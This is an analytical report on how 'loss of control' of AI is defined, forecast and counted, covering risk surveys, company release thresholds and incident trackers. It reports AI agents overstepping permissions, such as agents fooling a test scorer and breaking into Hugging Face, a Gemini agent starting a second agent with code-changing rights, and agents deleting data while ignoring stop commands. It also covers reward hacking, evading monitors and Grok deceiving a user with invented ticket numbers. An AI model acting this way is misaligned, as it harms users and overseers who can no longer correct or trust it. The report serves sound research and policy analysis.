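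Gruetzemacher's scheme ranks losses of control by how hard it is to regain control. OpenAI regained it by ending its own test runs, so the breach falls short of his definition, but it is unclear which of his two mildest types it resembles. METR's finding that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and not OpenAI's staff suggests an accident, and unplanned coordination among many agents is one of his examples of an accidental loss. But an accident should have ended when OpenAI took the package service offline on 4 July. Instead, the agents rebuilt their message board by another method the day after testing resumed. They adapted to countermeasures as an adversary would, but showed no sign of wanting to defeat the people behind them. A responder who had classed the breach as accidental would have trusted a cut-off that had already failed.

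The handover rates Level 0 on IST's scale, even though humanity has lost control of its future, because every system is working normally and shows none of the seven indicators. Scales of harm capture it only slightly better. MIT's tracker rates individual incidents and, as its makers point out, misses diffuse harms that build up over many events. Only Gruetzemacher's scheme covers the handover, because he asks whether people can regain control and doesn't require any system to have misbehaved.

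### What to call them

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the taxonomy, argues for reserving "loss of control" for grave events, because treating every degree alike invites overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. Stix and colleagues add that false alarms could lead people to dismiss the whole subject as speculation. Reserving the phrase would also match its use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and end most of the misunderstanding.

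The trouble is that people have to name an event before they know how it ends. On 19 July, when an alert finally led OpenAI to investigate fully, nobody could have said how much harm the agents had done. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which the moment of loss is hard to identify, especially in advance. "Deviation" is also a very mild word for hundreds of agents breaking into another company, and a developer that wanted to play down such an incident would gladly use it.

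A second remedy is to keep the phrase but always state the degree. *Signals in the Noise*, which treats loss of control as a matter of degree, shows why this is needed. Its summary says that a "Loss of Control Observatory" at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents, but later says that the paper's methods are untested against real-world incidents because nobody has confirmed any. Both statements can be true if the first refers to minor incidents and the second to grave ones, but readers have to work that out.

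Grades also cause confusion, however. Readers can't interpret "Level 2" without knowing which scale it comes from. Gruetzemacher's Class 2, for example, is a shutdown of critical infrastructure that would probably affect billions of people. A single scale also makes the handover look like a more extreme version of the Replit deletion, although no system in the handover disobeys anyone.

Separate words avoid this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come close when they distinguish loss of control *of* AI, where a system gets past its safety measures, from loss of control *to* AI, where people surrender control or find they can't resist. They compare this with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party while the system developed behaviour that nobody fully controlled. The distinction is useful, but the difference between "of" and "to" is easy to overlook.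 "Control failure" for the first and "disempowerment" for the second would be harder to confuse. The Hugging Face breach was a control failure that disempowered nobody, whereas the handover would disempower everybody with no control failure at all.

These terms have drawbacks too. "Control failure" describes the lockout but doesn't convey that a country lost tens of billions of dollars, so writers would still have to state the severity. "Disempowerment" is an odd name for extinction. Some researchers also use it for individuals who rely too heavily on a chatbot, so writers would have to specify "disempowerment of humanity" wherever the meaning was unclear.

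#### The case for one broad term

The main reason to keep a single term is that small and large losses may have common causes. IST found that all the summer's incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were switched off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A far more capable system could exploit the same conditions. A common name might encourage people who investigate small failures and people who worry about large ones to read each other's work.

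A broad term also draws attention to early signs. Introducing a Q&A with the researchers who wrote its scale, IST quoted Hemingway to say that control would go "Gradually, and then suddenly". If that is right, anyone who waits for a grave event before using the term will have ignored most of the warnings. In 2025, IST ran two exercises simulating a crisis at an AI laboratory, which convinced its researchers that policymakers had little idea what a loss of control could involve. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what the models can do.

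These are good reasons to watch small failures closely, but not to call them by the same name as large ones. Doctors monitor blood pressure because it helps predict strokes, without calling high blood pressure a minor stroke. With AI, nobody has yet established how well the small events predict the large ones, and a shared name makes it sound as if somebody has. False alarms are also likely to do more harm as agents become more common. A minister who receives a "loss of control" report every week, and sees nothing come of any of them, will probably stop reading them before a serious one arrives.

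It is therefore better for new writing to use separate terms and to state how harmful and how persistent each control failure is. It helps even more to follow Chin and colleagues and specify who lost control of what. "OpenAI lost control of a group of test agents for several days, and they broke into another company" is longer than "a Level 2 loss of control", but readers can understand it without a chart. Legislators have less freedom because "loss of control" is already in California's SB 53 and the EU code. Until they can amend such texts, the practical course is to attach a grade to the phrase and name the scale it comes from.

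## Risk estimates: what a probability of "loss of control" refers to

An official who hears that the chance of "loss of control" is 90% can't tell whether this means a single incident, which might call for better monitoring software, or humanity losing the ability to govern itself. A forecast is only usable if it includes a definition of the event and a date by which it would have to happen.

The probability of at least one loss-of-control incident in any given year is now close to 100%. Developers disclosed several in the summer of 2026, and there is no reason to expect a year without one. A rate, such as the number of incidents per million agent tasks, would be more informative than a probability. At the civilizational scale, published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a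 computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who thinks it is effectively zero.

### Two forecasters who seem to disagree

Suppose an official asks two forecasters, Ana and Ben, for the probability of "loss of control". Ana says 90%, meaning the chance that an AI agent exceeds its permissions and costs outsiders at least $10 million by the end of 2028. Ben says 2%, meaning the chance that humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its future by the end of 2036. When the official asks them both the same five questions in December 2026, they give identical answers (invented for this example).

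| What happens | Can people regain control? | By the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions and costs outsiders at least $10 million | Yes | 2028 | 90% | 90% |
| An agent exceeds its permissions and costs outsiders at least $10 billion | Yes | 2028 | 6% | 6% |
| An agent exceeds its permissions and costs outsiders at least $10 billion | Yes | 2036 | 27% | 27% |
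| Humanity loses the ability to steer its future | No | 2036 | 2% | 2% |
| Humanity loses the ability to steer its future | No | 2100 | 14% | 14% |

Raising the severity takes the answer from 90% to 6%. Moving the deadline from 2028 to 2036 brings it back up to 27%, simply because ten years offer more chances for something to go wrong than two. If the risk in each year is a constant r, the chance of at least one such event in n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Ben's 2% over ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.2%, which adds up to 14% by 2100. A journalist could make Ben sound seven times as worried just by changing the date. (The real risk is unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes, but a later deadline can only raise the total.)

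The estimate drops from 27% to 2% because Ana and Ben both believe that people would almost always regain control after a failure, even a very expensive one. If the official had averaged their first two answers, the result would have been 46%, which doesn't match anyone's estimate for any outcome.

A third forecaster, Carla, agrees with them on the first three questions but gives 30% for the fourth. She may expect far more capable systems by 2036, or be less confident that people would notice the danger and act together, and better wording won't remove that difference.

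### What recent panels forecast

Several surveys have asked about outcomes whose probabilities people quote as the risk of "loss of control". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers and reasons over several rounds and can revise their own. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, as of March 2026.

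In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey, of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question asking what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...".

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
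| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A catastrophe caused by AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI misalignment kills more than 1 million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable harm of another kind | 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with practical safety measures (means) |
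| Metaculus | Humanity goes extinct or nearly so | 2100 | 5%, of which AI accounts for about 3 points (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

None of these questions asks about "loss of control" by name. The first two are the closest real-world match to the case of Ana and Ben. Asked about the same year, the same panel gave a probability between 12 and 62 times lower for a global catastrophe than for the smaller event. For the smaller event, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public gave 35%.

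The 62% would be a poor estimate of the chance that an AI system defies its operator. The forecasters most often expected the event they were asked about to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and a criminal can carry out a cyberattack with an obedient system. The thresholds for deaths and financial damage are also far apart. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so 50 deaths come to $500 million, which is 1/200 of the financial threshold. The question about mass death, by contrast, omits some ways humanity could lose control of its future. It would not count a bloodless takeover or a handover to obedient systems that left everyone alive and comfortable.

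Saeri and colleagues' 17% is high next to these figures, especially for a deadline as early as 2030. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. Much of the gap comes from the thresholds. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The samples also differ. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who rated only the risks they knew about, and warn that these specialists may be more worried than other experts.

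The Delphi question is also somewhat ambiguous. Its scale covered ten areas of harm, and the top level included both $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The published average may therefore combine answers from experts who were imagining a financial crash with answers from experts who were imagining the end of democracy.

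The estimate also depends on which category is used. Besides misalignment, the experts rated power centralization (18.0%) and "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%), which covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. A writer could, with some justification, cite any of these as a "loss of control" figure. Adding them up would be wrong, because a single catastrophe could belong to several categories.

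### How far the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts worded its question to researchers in several ways, and mean estimates ranged from 9% to 19.4%, according to *Expert Opinion*, an online overview of such surveys. The median estimate was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and 10% for one about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI.

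These two medians can't both be right, because every catastrophe that results from failing to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, and the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to picture and so seem more likely, a well-known effect in research on judgement. But different researchers answered the two versions, so chance differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. People also favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and when answers cluster there, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

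Choosing between the mean and the median changes the result more than rewording the question did. For the general version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. People commonly report these same responses as either "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" or "AI researchers think there is a 16% chance."

The sample can matter even more. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers several explanations for the roughly tenfold gap, including who chose to attend, an added remark about AI developing "unimpeded", a multiple-choice format, and more than two years of progress in AI. Nobody can separate these effects, but the added remark seems unlikely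 to explain most of the gap.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people have written about it. The study's design is more useful. Each model gave a probability for the outcome and then chose the most likely cause from four categories. Almost all chose "loss of control", which in this study meant rogue AI. The phrase therefore described a cause of the catastrophe, while the 10% was the probability of the catastrophe from any cause. Reporting a "10% chance of loss of control" would misstate both what the phrase meant and what the 10% measured.

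People also misread prominent individuals' estimates in this way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list of estimates as the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, including the 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He combined the risk from the model itself with the risk from people, organisations and states, so his figure would include a war fought with obedient AI.

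*The Economics of p(doom)* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, so it also covers futures in which people survive but are permanently disempowered. Reporting it as extinction hides the distinction between these outcomes, on which forecasters might differ most.

### Are the experts really disagreeing?

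The 2026 safety report attributes the wide range of expert opinion on "loss of control" to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A better definition of the term would not settle these disagreements.

The best evidence that much of the disagreement is substantive comes from questions with little room for interpretation. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and it is fairly clear what extinction means. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Some of this spread is probably an artefact, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten thousand, but one in ten thousand and 37% are very different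 beliefs.

The Delphi study supports the same conclusion. Saeri and colleagues gave every participant the same definitions and used three rounds partly to clear up misunderstandings. Afterward, the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about most.

Field's survey suggests why, since many of the AI experts who took part were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps in Field's results, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. Unfamiliarity with AI safety could lead experts to disagree about what a question covers or about how likely the outcome is. An expert who has never heard of gradual disempowerment may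 not realise that a question includes it, but may also have good technical reasons to doubt that AI systems will resist correction.

Rewording the AI Impacts question changed the mean by a factor of about two, and asking about a more severe outcome changed the Forecasting Research Institute's figure by a factor of 12 or more. People who answered the same question about extinction differed by factors in the thousands. Most of the disagreement between estimates that both concern humanity's future is therefore probably real. If one of the estimates is instead about agents misbehaving, the apparent disagreement may come entirely from using "loss of control" to mean different things.

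The disagreement in the safety report is mostly of the second kind, because the report's definition excludes small incidents. We can't tell exactly how much is of each kind, since the report gives no probabilities and the experts it cites had not agreed to use its definition. Part of the disagreement is probably still verbal. Some experts may include a slow handover to obedient systems, while others think only of AI systems that resist control. Experts who agree that a handover is likely may also disagree about whether a comfortable one is severe enough to count. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement is verbal by asking each expert about a takeover, a handover and extinction separately, with a date for each. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk down into four component probabilities and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts for any of them.

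### What "weakly plausible" means

Some assessments avoid probabilities. In October 2026 Risto Uuk and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 experimental studies, and judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible". In their scheme, plausibility describes how good the evidence is and which way it points. They explicitly reject the reading "possible but unlikely", though many readers will take the phrase that way.

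They started with eight properties that might allow an AI system to escape control:

- agency, or pursuing goals independently
- autonomous replication, or copying itself to new computers
- goal misgeneralization
- persuasion
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how developers measure success
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, such as knowing when it is in a test
- strategic deception

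Three of the researchers then rated each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three points: whether the experiment measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property counted as "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found against it. If most were "reasonable", it counted as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

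For example, in one study, developers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In less than 1% of attempts, the models rewrote the code that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. The evidence received three "caution" ratings and a verdict of "weakly plausible" for reward hacking. Under the published rules, the verdict would have been the same if the models had cheated half the time, because it depends on the quality and direction of the evidence but not the size of the effect.

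Several studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 sets of ratings. Only one set reached the top level, and it was evidence against situational awareness. Six of the eight properties were judged weakly plausible, and situational awareness was judged weakly implausible. Autonomous replication was judged speculative because the two studies of it gave opposing evidence.

Uuk and colleagues don't combine these results into an estimate for loss of control as a whole, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. Their overall verdict only summarises the evidence across the eight properties. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the properties as necessary. If a system needs all eight to escape control, the case for escape can't be stronger than the case for the property with the weakest evidence, and the evidence on situational awareness pointed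 against escape. A defender could reply that this evidence is old, since the review covers models released up to mid-2025. Agents in the Hugging Face breach plainly knew that they were taking a test, because they spent days working out how to fool its scorer.

The verdict also depends on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, and that more generous ones would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Better experiments could also change the labels without any change in the danger. But researchers can't responsibly run some of the most realistic tests, such as letting a model try to copy itself across the internet.

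#### Two scales in one study

The study is motivated by loss of control at the civilizational scale. It opens with a warning about an irreversible loss of human control, and its policy advice relies on the possibility of permanent harm. But its definition is much broader. It requires only that developers be unable to predict or steer a system reliably, even if the loss is temporary and no one is hurt.

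By that definition, loss of control had already happened when the study appeared. Three months earlier, in July, OpenAI had failed for days to predict or steer its agents, so it would be strange to call such an event "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues avoid the contradiction by considering only systems that seek power and resist correction. They acknowledge that a system could meet their definition just by being unpredictable, but they don't assess that case. They also leave out passive loss of control, so their verdict doesn't cover the possibility that people hand over their future to systems that obey them.

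"Weakly plausible" is a careful judgement about laboratory evidence for eight properties in models that are now more than a year old. A regulator can use it to decide which experiments to fund next. It would be a mistake to enter it in a risk register as a low probability of either another Hugging Face breach or permanent disempowerment.

### Company thresholds

AI developers face a practical version of the same problem, because they need something they can measure before they release a model. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, for a time measured dishonesty. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) illustrates the risk of loss of control with a superintelligent system that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc on the public, but the condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie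 with its answers when asked neutrally.

Honesty matters for control because a model that misleads its developers is harder to correct. But a model could lie in 49% of these tests and pass, and one that never lied could still break out of a sandbox. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is a little too strong, but the benchmark can't show whether a system could escape or whether anyone could stop it.

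xAI did not always keep to its own limit. In 2025 it released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that people would use it mainly for coding. The first argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks. The second is hard to accept for smaller ones, because coding agents caused both the Replit and the PocketOS deletions.

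xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4, in a table of "loss of control evaluations". The table also includes overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. In one sycophancy test, a user asks which element is missing from a list of those in baking soda and wrongly suggests nitrogen. A model that agrees is unreliable, but nobody has lost control of it in either sense. A more relevant audit in the card found that the model worked against its user's interests in 14% of scenarios built to provoke sabotage. This measures incident-scale risk under deliberately extreme conditions.

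xAI has since dropped the honesty threshold. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, takes its definition of loss of control from the EU code and mentions neither MASK nor any numerical limit for this risk. It refers instead to behavioural tests, trial deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after release. xAI still trains its models against deception and may still run the benchmark, but a dishonesty rate is no longer its published test for release. The new approach fits the risk better, though outsiders can no longer check whether a model has passed.

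OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also follows the EU code's definition, but it measures capability instead. It addresses risks of severe harm, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. Such incidents are far more serious than a deleted database but far less serious than the end of human self-government. The framework sorts models into three tiers by how independently they can work and how well they can deceive. A Tier 1 model can complete well-defined tasks and deceives only when heavily prompted. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and its developers can no longer rule out that it is escaping their control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

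These tiers are a sensible guide to what a model *could* do, but they are not estimates of how likely anyone is to lose control. OpenAI's agents did not need Tier 3 stealth in the summer of 2026, because staff saw an early alert and let the run continue. How well people understand the warnings they receive can matter as much as a model's tier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was revising its separate Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Such monitoring could well make incidents rarer or shorter.

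OpenAI also has the larger meaning in mind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write of preserving "humanity's control over its own future". A model's tier can't show whether people still have that control, because they could lose it to systems that never deceive anyone. Finding out would require measuring institutions as well as models, for example by testing whether a ministry could still do its work with its AI systems switched off for a month.

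## Counting loss-of-control incidents

The most widely quoted figures on loss-of-control incidents are totals, not rates. Many of them come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) runs with money from the AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the Observatory's method in *Scheming in the wild*.

The researchers searched the social network X, where people post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving, because they wanted evidence that tests can't provide. A model that misbehaves in a laboratory may be reacting to a contrived set-up, or may have detected that it is being tested. Databases built from news stories tend to miss cases that are technical and hurt nobody.

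### How the count works

The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, and carried an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded 94.6% of them. The study's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts", but at this stage the researchers knew only that each had an image or a link and might be relevant.

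Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and scored it from 0 to 9 for how strongly it suggested scheming or related behaviour. Jokes, advertisements, ordinary errors and behaviour that users had deliberately provoked were supposed to score low. To qualify, a post had to score at least 5, which meant there was clear evidence that an AI system had acted against someone's intentions or concealed something, and an innocent explanation was less likely. Excluding experiments, 895 posts qualified. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

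Merging posts about the same event matters because one striking story can produce many posts. In February 2026 an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running personal agents, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. That event accounts for 112 of the 895 posts but only one of the 698 incidents.

The merging was less successful with Replit. The study's appendix lists five posts about the company's coding tool as five separate incidents. According to its descriptions, two concern the deletion of a database with more than 1,200 executives' records, two concern a wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' failures. The database is evidently Jason Lemkin's, so his case was counted at least twice, although it happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few extra incidents barely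 change the total of 698, but the inclusion of his case shows that the study counts incidents by the date of the post, not the event. The appendix describes the merging as manual review, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring for those 52 posts, but the researchers had chosen them to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts scored for the study qualified. If the model had wrongly passed one in 500 of the unsuitable posts, those errors would account for about 365 of the 895, and a test on 52 posts would probably not have revealed the problem.

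### What it found

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growth in complaints about AI therefore does not fully explain the increase in incidents.

Almost three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. None scored 9, and one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

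Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. But Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work, and Kiro, a coding agent used inside Amazon's cloud business, caused a 13-hour outage. The researchers caution that the more serious harms are also the hardest to attribute to scheming, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions could have done the same damage.

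### From "scheming-related" to "loss of control"

Scheming requires both misalignment and concealment, but the study counted an incident as "scheming-related" if it showed either one. An agent that openly publishes code after its user has forbidden it to do so would qualify.

The study's introduction uses "loss of control" in the 2026 safety report's sense, for an outcome much worse than any of the 698 incidents, which scheming might one day make possible. But the abstract mentions detecting "loss of control incidents", apparently in a looser sense, and the charts are headed "AI misalignment incidents".

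Other descriptions soon dropped the qualification. CLTR announced the Observatory on its website as a prototype for detecting "AI control incidents". Common Dreams, a news site, reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming", leaving out "related". By late August 2026, when the Observatory gave The Guardian its July figures, the usual name was "loss of control incidents". The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) described AI systems "escaping users' control". The Royal Australian Air Force used the July figure in a learning exercise.

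The criterion for counting a case had hardly changed with the new name. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a case still counted if there was clear evidence of scheming or something related to it, though the new name did not make this clear.

Many of the cases are losses of control at the scale of a single incident. Yue could not stop her agent by telling it to stop. In another case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia to give its user the place, and then could not put the stranger back.

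Other cases don't fit the term "loss of control" well. Grok deceived a user for months by citing review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist, but it is hard to say what the user had lost control of. A stranger manipulated an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund into handing over about $270,000, which is closer to fraud.

The study also leaves out cases that people would expect a count of loss-of-control incidents to include. It excludes experiments, so it omits the Hugging Face breach and the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, even though the Institute funds the count. Both took place in July 2026 and were among the most serious incidents of the year.

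### What the count can show

The study is most useful for showing that a kind of behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, since one authentic transcript is enough to show this. For example, a user reported that Gemini, while restricted to planning, had started a second agent with permission to change code. The researchers also found, without looking for it, that some models wrongly identified their situation as a test and adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

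Screenshots can be faked, and users can exaggerate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that they told the scoring model to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be unreliable, but a cluster of similar ones is worth investigating. This is a good defence of using the count as an early warning, but it is less helpful for estimating rates, because a medicines regulator can estimate how many people take a drug, while the Observatory has no equivalent figure for AI agents.

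*Signals in the Noise* also supports the method, rating users' transcripts as highly feasible to collect and highly valuable for detection. But Shaffer Shane was the paper's expert adviser, so this support is not quite independent.

#### Changes over time

The count can also show whether reports are rising or falling, but not why. The study period included the launch of OpenClaw and of several models designed to work as agents. If people had given agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean that agents were behaving about as well as before. The comparison with the 1.7-fold rise in posts doesn't rule this out, because use of agents can grow much faster than talk about them. Agents can also do things chatbots can't, such as delete a database, so a move from chatbots to agents would produce more alarming screenshots even if the underlying models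 were no worse. The researchers acknowledge that they lack the total number of interactions and can't measure how prone models are to scheme.

Publicity is another possible cause. Merging duplicates keeps the 112 posts about Yue's inbox from being counted as separate incidents, but it doesn't correct for people who read about her case and then posted about their own mishaps. Her case occurred in the busiest month of the study. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach could have had a similar effect in late July.

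Whether the July figures show an increase depends on which months they are compared with. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July and 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) based its headline on that rise. But July's count works out to 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day the study had found in February and March. If the method stayed the same, the count fell in the spring and then returned to its earlier level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written brief, gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which would be a record by only about an eighth.

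The longer-run total also suggests that the steep winter rise did not continue. DoNews reports 1,664 incidents by 9 August but gives no starting date, while Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 for 2026 alone. Either way, at least 319 of the 1,664 came before mid-March, which leaves at most 1,345 for the next 150 days, or about nine a day.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users never post and many developers are bound by confidentiality. They are probably right. But under-reporting affects the trend only if the share of incidents that go unreported has changed, and nobody knows whether it has.

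#### Severity

The study's 0-to-9 score measures the strength of the evidence, not the harm. Under its instructions, a well-documented minor incident should outrank a dramatic claim with no proof, which is why the worst outcome of the highest-scoring case was a hostile blog post. The researchers scored harm separately, but the headline total doesn't show it.

The Observatory has also said that a growing share of its cases are of "higher severity". Eastern Eye explains that severity here means the degree of deception or misalignment, and that most of the cases did no significant harm. An agent that lied elaborately about a trivial task could therefore rank above one that wiped a hospital's records and admitted it.

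The total also can't show how close a catastrophe is, because a count of small incidents can't establish whether they are precursors of large ones. The total is easy to misuse with a warning scale such as IST's, which rises as incidents become more widespread. Someone who applied that scale to the Observatory's 306 cases might raise the level at once, although most of those cases are far milder than the handful IST had in mind.

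### Lists based on harm

Other lists start from harm, or from an agent's conduct in tests, and so collect quite different events.

| List | Source of cases | What qualifies | Includes tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | Evidence of misalignment or concealment | No, under the study's rules |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by AI | Harm linked to AI (an "incident") or plausible future harm (a "hazard") | Yes |
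| AI Incident Database | Published reports, chosen by editors | Harm linked to AI, including misuse by people | Yes |
| METR's catalogue | METR's own tests, developers' documents, private disclosures | An agent clearly acting against its user's intention | Yes, unless designed to provoke misbehaviour |

The OECD monitor held about 18,700 incidents and hazards by the end of October 2026. The bank Barclays cut 5% of its workforce after AI had made some of its work more efficient. The monitor classed this as an incident because people had lost their jobs, although nobody had lost control of any AI system. It classed a health authority's warning about apps that identify mushrooms as a hazard because nobody had yet been poisoned.

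The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27. Only 11 came under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and most of those involved people using or tricking AI systems. Judging by the titles, about three describe an agent that clearly departed from what its operator wanted: Yue's emails, the Hugging Face breach, and a Claude model that posted details of a sandbox escape on public websites. The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

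The gap is weak evidence of which list is better. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database included only a small fraction of their cases, as one would expect, since it mainly covers harm. Atherton warns against using the size of the database's clusters to judge how often incidents happen. For instance, it has many entries from Kosovo partly because Atherton decided to search the local press there.

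METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closest to the Observatory in the kind of incident it covers, but it lists only 44 cases. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, which found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and METR included the cases it considered most interesting. The total of 44 therefore depends on METR's selection as much as on how agents behaved.

#### One breach, seven entries

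The Hugging Face breach shows how much these rules can change a total. The AI Incident Database lists it as a single entry, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports. Under the study's rules, it would not count because it began in a test.

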